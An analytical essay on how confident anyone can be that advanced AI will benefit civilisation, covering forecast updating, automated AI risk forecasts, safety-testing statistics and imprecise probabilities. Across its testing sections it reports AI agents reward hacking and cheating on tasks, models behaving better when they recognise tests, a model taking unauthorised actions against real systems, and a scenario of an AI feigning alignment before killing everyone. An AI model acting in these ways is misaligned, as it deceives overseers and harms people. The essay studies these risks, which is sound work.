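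An optimist who is 95 percent confident starts with an uncertainty of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. If they eventually learn the answer, their uncertainty falls to zero, so they should expect the squared changes in their confidence to add up to 0.0475 by then. Suppose they read a worrying report, fall to 80 percent, and return to 95 percent a month later. The squares of those two changes add up to 0.15² + 0.15², or 0.045. That is nearly the whole total they should expect before learning the answer, yet they are as uncertain as when they started.

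One swing does not prove bad updating, because 0.0475 is an average. An optimist who turns out to be wrong has to move from 95 percent to zero, a squared movement of 0.9025 if it happens in one step, while one who turns out to be right may move very little. But repeated large swings should be rare. Someone at 95 percent who updates correctly has at most a 25 percent chance of ever falling to 80, because even if they became certain in every other case, the average would be 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95. From 80 percent, the chance of getting back to 95 is at most 84 percent (80 ÷ 95). The chance of falling to 80 and returning to 95 is therefore at most about 21 percent, and the chance of doing so three times is less than 1 percent. An optimist whose confidence falls and recovers this much with every month's news is overreacting.

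The test applies to pessimists in the same way. A credence of 5 percent in disaster also has an uncertainty of 0.0475, which is the sum of squared changes that somebody starting at 5 percent should expect. Each swing in Carlsmith's central estimate from 1 to 10 percent and back adds 0.0162, so three of them would exceed that sum.

Too little movement can also be a bad sign. Someone who goes from 50 to 95 percent reduces their uncertainty by 0.2025, but if they get there in nine steps of five points, the squared movements add up to only 0.0225. A run of small steps in the same direction suggests they should have seen more of the change coming. AI forecasters who raise their predictions a little every year, and are still too low every year, may be making this mistake.

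The test cannot confirm that 95 percent is the right number. Someone who says 95 percent every year regardless of the news passes, as does someone who always says 5 percent, because their credence never moves and their uncertainty never falls, so both sides of the equation are zero. To find fault with any confidence, a researcher also needs many revisions, preferably on many questions, and few people write down their credence about AI more than once or twice. A revised definition can also look like a change of mind. An optimist who drops to 60 percent after deciding that benefit requires human control may have learned nothing new about AI.

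### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

AI models can produce long-range forecasts as often as anyone likes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard launched in September 2026. AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on an index of general AI capability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The forecasts run weekly, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The headline forecast is the median of the four models' forecasts.

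| Median forecast, 10 September 2026 | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

As on LEAP, a catastrophe means the death of at least about a tenth of the world's people. Anyone who accepts the 12.3 percent can therefore be at most about 88 percent confident of benefit by 2100. The models' estimates were higher than those of LEAP's human experts, who gave 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100 on a similar question.

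For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5 percent (Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). The median, which is the average of the middle two, was 6 percent, so those two estimates were both between 4.5 and 7.5 percent. Three of the models were fairly close together, and Opus 5 was far below them. If the institute had used only Opus 5, its estimate would have been a quarter of the published one and slightly lower than the human experts'.

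AIRO also covers smaller harms, including cyber incidents, epidemics caused by people, and incidents involving misaligned AI. It forecasts how likely the total damage is to reach certain levels, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in losses. Some of the forecasts look only six months ahead, so people can check fairly soon whether the models overestimate or underestimate damage. These checks work well alongside early indicators. But accurately forecasting losses from cyberattacks doesn't guarantee accuracy about the death of 800 million people, and for the rarest harms even the short-range forecasts will take a very long time to check.

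### How well AI models forecast

The case for taking such numbers seriously rests on the models' short-range results. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about data series, such as share prices, and questions from prediction sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the prediction-site questions, which often require more judgement about one-off events.

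The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally forecast and update in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair.

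A more serious problem is that forecasters can copy market prices. That is sensible for an election with a good price, but there is no good price to copy for extinction. GPT-4.5, an older model, gave forecasts that had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it received, which is close to copying. Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August reliably beat the market price they received. The superforecasters' median didn't either, though it and Cassi's system came close.

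Metaculus recruits people for each contest, so its results depend less on an old human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question, meaning they typically gave about 22 percent more probability to what happened. Their lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, a gap easily explained by chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

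de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition that August. de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. So the progress is real, and on short-range questions the choice between a good AI system and a good human forecaster no longer matters much.

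Alexander lists three kinds of question on which this skill is unproven. The first is conditional forecasts, which ask what will happen if something else does. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on these about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. AIRO relies on such forecasts to estimate how risk would change if AI capabilities advanced faster than expected. The models' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 1.42 times as high when they assumed faster progress over the next six months, but nobody knows how reliable that factor is.

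Alexander's second kind is causal forecasts, which are forecasts of what difference an action makes. Since nobody can replay history, researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play on, as many times as they like, to see what difference it makes. If models forecast these differences well, that will show they can separate cause from coincidence, at least in a game.

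The third is AI progress, which both AI forecasters and people have underestimated. In the summer of 2026, both gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before it solved one. The optimist's claim involves all three kinds of question, because it depends on what will happen if people build advanced AI, how much of the result AI will have caused, and how capable AI will become.

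### Are AI models independent witnesses?

Agreement among four models is weaker evidence than it would be if they made their mistakes independently, because they learn from much of the same text and can read the same websites. All four of AIRO's original models also came from two companies. If, to take a made-up figure, the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.8, the average of four equally accurate models would be only about as good as 1.2 independent forecasts. Metaculus found that adding more AI systems can even hurt. In its summer contest, a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best did.

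Models that search the web can also pick up other people's mistakes. The institute's announcement of AIRO repeats the misreading of Amodei's 25 percent as the chance of human extinction, and a model that looks up expert opinion will find the same error on many other pages. If people then cite the model's forecast as new evidence, they will count the original error twice.

The companies that train AI models also sell them, and could make them too reassuring about AI, deliberately or not. A badly misaligned model might also have a reason to say that AI is safe. A low estimate of the danger is therefore weaker evidence from an AI model than from a disinterested forecaster, because a deceptive model in a dangerous world might give the same answer as an honest model in a safe one. AIRO shows no obvious sign of this, since its estimates for 2050 and 2100 are higher than the human experts'. But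 a good record on elections and share prices would not rule out the problem, because a model could forecast those honestly and still mislead people about AI.

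## What tests of present AI systems can support

The behaviour of present AI models is evidence about the future. If developers test a model thousands of times and it never does anything dangerous, that seems like a good reason for confidence. The strength of that reason depends on how many tests they ran, what the tests covered, and whether future systems will resemble the tested ones.

### Testing without failures

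Suppose a machine fails in a proportion *p* of trials, and the result of one trial doesn't affect another. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 5 percent, the chance of a clean record is about 60 percent after ten trials and 5.1 percent after 58. The 59th trial brings it below 5 percent:

**0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485**

An engineer who sees 59 passes and no failures can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence in the statistician's sense, that the failure rate is below 5 percent, because a worse machine would probably have failed at least once. A credence would be almost the same here, since someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would be 95 percent sure of this after 58 passes. (The rule of succession gives 95 percent after only 18 passes, but that is the chance that the next trial succeeds.) If one trial fails,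 the engineer needs 93 trials in all to support the same claim.

There is a handy approximation. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record is roughly:

**p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

So 300 clean trials support a failure rate below 1 percent, and three million support one below 1 in a million.

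The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) why testing cannot support the strongest safety claims. Regulators wanted catastrophic failures of airliners' flight-control software to occur less than once in a billion hours. By the approximation above, 95 percent confidence in that rate requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

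Littlewood and Strigini also asked how likely software is to keep working after it has run for some time without failing, if we started with no idea of its failure rate. They found about a 50 percent chance that it will run for as long again without failing. The same calculation gives 95 percent only for a period one-nineteenth as long as the record. On that basis alone, a system would need a failure-free record of 456 years before we could be 95 percent confident that it would run from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050 without failing.

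### What counts as a trial

These calculations assume that the trials resemble the situation we care about. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* gives the example of a charity whose AI agent handles donor records. If the agent leaks nothing in 10,000 tests, the charity has observed only that it did not leak in those tests. The claim that it will not leak in everyday use goes beyond this observation, and the claim that it cannot leak goes much further.

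An optimist who wants to test the claim that advanced AI will benefit civilisation has difficulty deciding what counts as a trial. If each task is a trial, there are billions of them, and they can show that AI systems rarely fail at ordinary work. But at a billion tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in a million would still mean 1,000 failures a day, and the claim depends on how bad the worst failures are.

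We could count each new model as a trial. The security company Gray Swan has published safety reports on 78 models, none of which has caused a global catastrophe. If these were 78 independent trials, we could be 95 percent confident that the risk per model is below about 3.8 percent. But a risk of 3.8 percent per model would mean a 95 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 78 models, so this limit is not reassuring. Many of the models are also closely related, so the trials are not independent, and all of the models are weaker than the systems that the optimist's claim is about.

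The claim itself concerns one civilisation building advanced AI once. There have been no trials of that.

Even trials of single tasks may not be independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the checker had accepted the work, 94 percent of them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Someone who tested these agents one at a time could see a long run of honest work and badly underestimate how often they would cheat in a group.

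### The argument from gradual correction

Optimists can answer that developers will reach advanced AI gradually, by releasing a series of systems that are each somewhat more capable than the last. Millions of people use each system, so they find its faults while it is still too weak to do lasting damage, and the developers fix those faults before building the next. Developers have commercial reasons to fix them, since few businesses will pay for an agent that deletes their files or invents results. Training has also produced models that mostly cooperate with people, which was far from certain in advance. If this continues, the last step to advanced AI will be a small one from a system that people already understand and trust.

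The psychologist Steven Pinker made a short version of this argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, describing AI as a technology that people develop in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. In their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope added the technical argument that developers can inspect every number inside an AI model and adjust all of them during training, whereas parents cannot see or edit a child's brain. They also expected models to learn human values early, from human writing, before becoming capable of deceiving anyone. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 percent. They were writing about the chatbots of 2023, before AI agents could work unaided for hours.

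Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a much more detailed case about the developer's own models. It argues that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known faults should do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". The last claim rests on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. The report treats each kind as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so "very unlikely" depends on combining them. The combination supports that stronger claim if the four can fail separately, but a model that hid its faults whenever it recognised a test could undermine both the tests of finished models and much of the experience with earlier ones.

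Some evidence supports the argument from gradual correction by showing that companies sometimes give up speed when things go wrong. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that after a series of incidents in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

A rough calculation shows how well correction would have to work. Suppose it takes ten more generations of models to reach advanced AI, each generation has a 20 percent chance of a new fault that could be catastrophic, and developers catch 95 percent of those faults in time. The risk is then 1 percent per generation, and the chance of getting through all ten is about 90 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, developers would have to catch more than 97 percent of the faults, and maintain that rate as the systems became more capable than the people checking them. The required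 rate would be higher still if the calculation included misuse and other ways the outcome could be bad.

### Finding the faults

Developers can correct only the faults they find. Gray Swan, whose benchmarks are independent of the developers, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design, which uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, the user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store, and the agent deleted a large file that another team was using.

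The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column gives the chance that 59 independent runs, drawn at random from the scenarios, would contain no cheating.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of 59 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 62% |
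| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% | almost 0 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% | almost 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% | almost 0 |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, so these companies have apparently found ways to make cheating rare, as an optimist would predict. But Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked lower and were still released as commercial products, so commercial pressure alone doesn't guarantee dependable models.

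It is an open question whether cheating on routine tasks is connected to far more serious behaviour, such as taking over the world. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that it is. InternetUA also mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways. Falling rates of cheating are good news about larger dangers if the connection is real, but if it is weak, a rate of either 0.8 percent or 62.8 percent would be little help in estimating the risk of catastrophe.

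The measurements also depend on detecting cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. Testers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot cheating, but *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both can be unreliable. Efroni plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This works well for the planted loopholes, but a model may find others.

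A test in which no failures were observed is weaker evidence if testers may have missed some. If they notice only half of all failures, they need 119 trials with no observed failures, rather than 59, to support a failure rate below 5 percent. This assumes that they miss failures at random, but they may miss a whole category. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, in which the company found a fourth incident a month later. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. The incidents are partly evidence about human error, because the instructions told the models that they were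 in a simulation with no internet access, when a mistake had connected them to the internet.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument in October 2026. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than that safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Material omitted from the public version also led them to think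 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

This evidence is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it gives very little support for optimism about advanced AI. A safety argument based on a model's limited ability fails once models gain that ability, and advanced AI has it by definition.

It is also getting harder to show that a model's abilities are limited. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of information from Anthropic. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic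 risks from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's rating of the risk from its models has also risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from the models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company's rating was "low", although it thought the evidence might still support "very low". If correction were keeping ahead of capability, we would expect the rating to stay the same or fall. But one change of rating is weak evidence, and the company may have become more careful.

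### Repairing a fault or hiding it

When a developer retrains a model that misbehaved and it passes the next round of tests, the training may have removed the fault, or the model may now recognise tests and behave better in them. Some recent models recognise tests at least some of the time.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 percent in Fable 5.1, but from 34 to 7 percent in its successor, Fable 5.2. The experiment used only one task, and the paper calls the work "very tentative". The newer model cheated less even without the line, so some of the improvement was probably real, but a tester who saw only the 7 percent would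 have underestimated cheating without the line by a factor of almost five.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 test runs in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of them, the model took unauthorised actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations. Newer models behaved better when researchers investigated. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

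Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise the test. Suppose a safe model would pass a set of tests 99 percent of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 5 percent of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 20, which should raise confidence that the model is safe from 50 percent to just over 95. If a dangerous model would pass 80 percent of the time because it recognises the tests, the ratio is 1.24, and a pass should raise confidence from 50 percent to only 55. Running more tests of the same kind would hardly help, because a model that recognises one would probably recognise the others.

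Inspecting the numbers inside a model, which Belrose and Pope discuss, may reveal signs of a hidden aim even when the model behaves well in a test. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what these numbers mean, have made progress, but the method is better at finding problems than at ruling them out. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who hopes interpretability will be able to demonstrate misalignment but thinks that failing to find any "tells us little".

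### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Even a perfect test of today's models would not by itself show how later models will behave. The optimist has to argue that later systems will behave well because present ones do and developers will train them in similar ways. This inference is reasonable over small steps, and engineers rely on it when they modify a bridge or an engine. It can fail if a new ability changes what the system does. A model that could not succeed at deceiving its developers has little to gain from trying, so its honesty is weak evidence of what a more capable model would do. Anthropic lists this among its report's limitations, noting that both abilities and behavioural tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

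Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks this gap will not close in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He uses this rough figure to express how many basic disputes about AI remain open. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them before it is too late to change course, and he wants developers to pause now. In an interview that Reed summarises, Irving accepts that the companies have plausible safety plans, but points out that all the evidence for those plans comes from models still less capable than humans in important respects.

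Irving is right that the most important test, whether a system that could take over would choose not to, can be run directly only by building such a system. Other disputes, such as whether training removes cheating or teaches models to conceal it, are easier to investigate early. But being very unsure is not in itself a reason to choose a probability of 50 percent rather than 10.

The speed at which AI passes human ability affects how many chances there will be to correct mistakes. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *The Problem*, argue that there may be very few. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They cite the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. But Go has fixed rules and a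 clear winner, and a program can practise by playing millions of games against itself. Nobody can practise running a country or a laboratory that way, so progress in those areas may be slower and leave more time for correction. Like the optimists, these pessimists are reasoning from weaker systems to stronger ones, and their inference also has gaps.

Pinker (2026) comes closest to replying to Irving, though he was answering other people. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* criticises *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that includes a scenario in which a superintelligent AI behaves well until people believe they have solved alignment. The AI helps to end poverty and cure most diseases, then kills everyone. Pinker notes that 2027, which *AI 2027* had given as the most likely year, was only about six weeks away, although the forecast's median dates were later.

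Good behaviour in tests can be evidence against danger even if a dangerous AI might behave well while it waits. If bad behaviour would raise a pessimist's fear, good behaviour must lower it at least slightly, because their possible updates, weighted by how likely they think each one is, have to average to zero. The size of the drop depends on how likely a dangerous model would be to misbehave early. A pessimist who thinks this very unlikely can discount good behaviour, but then can't treat the incidents of 2026 as strong confirmation either, unless a safe model would have been even less likely to cause them.

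Cotra thinks the whole field lacks settled ways of measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. It is hard to tell whether good scores come from better behaviour or from training models to do well on the benchmarks. She considers it difficult to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, while the optimist's claim covers decades.

### Good behaviour and social benefit

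Tests of AI models measure what a model does when somebody uses it. Whether society gains also depends on who uses it, what for, and how everyone else responds. An honest and competent AI accountant could pass every test that Gray Swan runs and still put human accountants out of work. Whether people end up better off would depend on whether they find other work or get a share of the gains some other way. In *Import AI 477*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) recounts telling an International Monetary Fund meeting that humanity can share in AI's benefits if it exercises "proper foresight and restraint". Benchmarks can't show whether governments and companies will do so.

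A model that resists about 97 percent of attempts to misuse it can still help dangerous people if many of them try, or if one keeps trying. Gray Swan tests how well models resist people who try to trick them into helping with biological weapons, and each attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra has a 2.9 percent chance of success. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 of them would have a 77 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

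A model with obvious faults can still be worth having. Many people would accept an assistant that cut corners on 4 percent of its tasks if it helped researchers find a cure for malaria. Researchers could measure such benefits by giving AI tools to randomly chosen hospitals or schools and comparing their results with those of the others. These trials would be much better evidence of social benefit than any test of a model's honesty, but they would measure only the local effects of present tools. A similar trial could not measure the effect of advanced AI on civilisation as a whole, because there would be no separate civilisation to use as a control group.

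Even if testing proved that people will keep control of every AI system they build, that would settle only the first of the four conditions for benefit discussed earlier. If each of the other three had an independent 95 percent chance of holding, the chance of a beneficial outcome would be only 86 percent.

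## Ranges, measures of ignorance, and decisions without a tested number

If neither history nor testing can establish a single probability of benefit, an optimist could give a range instead, such as 60 to 95 percent. A range looks more honest than a flat 95 percent, but it is useful only if it has a clear meaning and people can act on it.

### Credences as ranges

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a person whose credence is a range to a committee. Each member has a precise credence, and the range covers all of them. When evidence arrives, every member updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose the members' credences in a beneficial outcome run from 60 to 95 percent, and they learn something that is four times as likely if the outcome will be beneficial as if it won't. The lowest credence rises to 86 percent and the highest to 99, so the range narrows.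 If the members also disagree about how strong the evidence is, the range can widen.

A range can also follow from precise estimates. Suppose each of the four conditions for benefit discussed earlier has a 95 percent chance of holding, but we don't know how their failures are connected. The chance that all four hold could be anything from 80 to 95 percent. It is 80 percent if no two failures occur together, because the four 5 percent risks add up to 20 percent. It is 95 percent if all the failures occur together. Anyone who picks a number in between is assuming something about how the failures are connected.

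Some of the support for ranges comes from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. A range fits both if these people prefer bets with known odds, since the chance of red is exactly a third while the chance of blue is anywhere from zero to two-thirds. But they may simply suspect that whoever offers the bet knows what is in the urn.

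Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argued that a perfectly rational person would never have a range of probabilities for a claim. He thinks nobody has given a good account of how a person with a range should act. He admits that ranges are tempting when any exact number seems arbitrary, as when a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and we have to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

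His main example uses two bets, which we can adapt to AI. Suppose someone's credence in a beneficial outcome runs from 30 to 95 percent, and they know that they will be offered these bets one after the other:

- **Bet A:** lose $10 if AI is beneficial, win $15 if it is not.
- **Bet B:** win $15 if AI is beneficial, lose $10 if it is not.

Bet A is attractive on its own only to someone whose credence is below 60 percent, and Bet B only to someone whose credence is above 40 percent. The range extends past both thresholds, so it seems reasonable to refuse either bet on its own. But a person who refuses both gives up the $5 that taking both would guarantee.

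One solution is to bet as if the credence were the midpoint of the range, 62.5 percent. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too vague to support a credence of exactly 62.5 percent, it is also too vague to make a ticket that pays $100 worth exactly $62.50.

Another solution is to say that refusing Bet A narrows the range, so the person then wants Bet B. Elga points out that, on this view, putting on a rain poncho should make people more confident that it will rain. A third solution requires people to plan ahead and keep to their plans. Elga answers that Bet B offers the same money whether or not the person has already refused Bet A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

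Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, later withdrew part of the argument, accepting that one rule for acting on a range survives his criticism. The rule is to judge each option by its expected result according to the committee member most pessimistic about it, then choose the option with the best result. A person who follows this rule can foresee that they will take Bet B if they take Bet A and refuse it otherwise, so they take both and collect the $5. But the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, which would be a bad practice in a field where there is so much left to learn.

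Other philosophers reject more of the argument. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions about sequences of decisions are too strong, and that people with ranges can choose rationally without those assumptions. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler also finds a gap in Elga's argument.

Most people who say "60 to 95 percent" are unsure what they think, and a range reports this accurately. They are not perfectly rational agents with a settled policy on bets, but Elga's example is still a useful warning to them. A government with this range might refuse to fund AI research because the chance of benefit could be as low as 60 percent, and refuse to fund safety work because it could be as high as 95 percent. Each refusal would look reasonable alone, but the government might have done better by funding both.

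### The weight of the evidence

Two people can both be 95 percent confident and have very different amounts of evidence. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that whether new evidence raises or lowers a probability, "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He called the amount of evidence the weight of the argument. The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes it from the balance of the evidence, or how far the evidence favours one side. If a coin has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, the chance of heads next time is about 50 percent. Most people would also say 50 percent for a coin they knew nothing about, but they would have no evidence for that number.

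Suppose Ana and Ben each use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate how likely a new technology is to be beneficial. Ana's record has 18 successes and no failures, and Ben's has 189 successes and nine failures. The rule gives both of them 95 percent. If the next technology is harmful, Ana's estimate falls to about 90 percent and Ben's only to 94.5.

No such record exists for advanced AI, but weight can still affect how people respond to news. Suppose Ana and Ben are both 95 percent confident that AI will be beneficial, and a company then discovers that its best model has been deceiving its developers for months. If Ana thinks this discovery is ten times as likely in a bad future as in a good one, her confidence should fall to 66 percent. If Ben thinks it is only twice as likely, his should fall to about 90 percent. Asking two optimists how they would react to the same news can therefore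 reveal a difference between them, even if both start at 95 percent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this property resilience, and people who defend precise credences use it to explain the weight of evidence without ranges. Joyce would instead assign the unknown coin a range from 0 to 100 percent and the fair coin exactly 50 percent. But the width of a range is an unreliable measure of the amount of evidence. If two equally trustworthy witnesses contradict each other about a coin, we have more evidence than before they spoke, but the range may still be wide.

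Resilience is not always a good sign either. Ben may be hard to move because he has studied AI for years, or because he is stubborn. If he has good evidence, he should be able to say what it is.

### Belief and Plausibility

Some risk analysts prefer to report the amount of ignorance directly. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends a method called Dempster–Shafer theory. Lohn argues that probability suits randomness, but most of our uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance.

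Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. We could ask three different questions about the next roll:

- **How strongly does the evidence support a star?** We know of one star among six sides, so the answer is 1/6. This is the *Belief* in a star.
- **How far does the evidence leave room for a star?** Only two sides are definitely blank, so the answer is 4/6. This is the *Plausibility* of a star.
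- **How likely is a star?** One of the three sides we have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.

Belief in an outcome and Belief in its opposite don't have to add up to 1. If a witness who is 80 percent reliable accuses someone of murder, we have a Belief of 80 percent in the person's guilt but no evidence of innocence, so the other 20 percent is ignorance.

Lohn writes such an assessment as three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for an outcome, the evidence against it, and ignorance. For a star on the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The rest follows from them:

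**Belief = for**

**Plausibility = 1 − against**

**probability = for ÷ (for + against)**

We can use these formulas to describe two very different people who both say advanced AI has a 95 percent chance of being beneficial.

| | Well-informed optimist [0.95, 0.05, 0] | Mostly ignorant optimist [0.19, 0.01, 0.80] |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of benefit | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Belief in benefit | 0.95 | 0.19 |
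| Plausibility of benefit | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Plausibility of no benefit | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The ignorant optimist has little evidence, but nearly all of it is encouraging. A policymaker who heard only "95 percent" from each of them would not know that for one of them a bad outcome is still highly plausible.

An analyst who treated the well-informed optimist as only 20 percent reliable would get the same numbers as the ignorant optimist's. Lohn describes this adjustment, which multiplies the evidence on both sides by the person's reliability and assigns the rest to ignorance. The adjustment never changes the result of the probability formula, which is a weakness of the formula. It would still give 95 percent even if the well-informed optimist were only 1 percent reliable.

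Using the formula in effect means assuming that what we don't know would turn out as favourably as what we do know. If we instead split the ignorance equally between benefit and no benefit, the ignorant optimist's probability of benefit would be 0.19 + 0.40, or 59 percent. The earlier formula for flawed arguments gives the same answer if an argument has a 20 percent chance of being sound, and the probability of benefit is 95 percent if it is sound and 50 percent if it is not. A person with this much ignorance should therefore not bet as if benefit were 95 percent likely.

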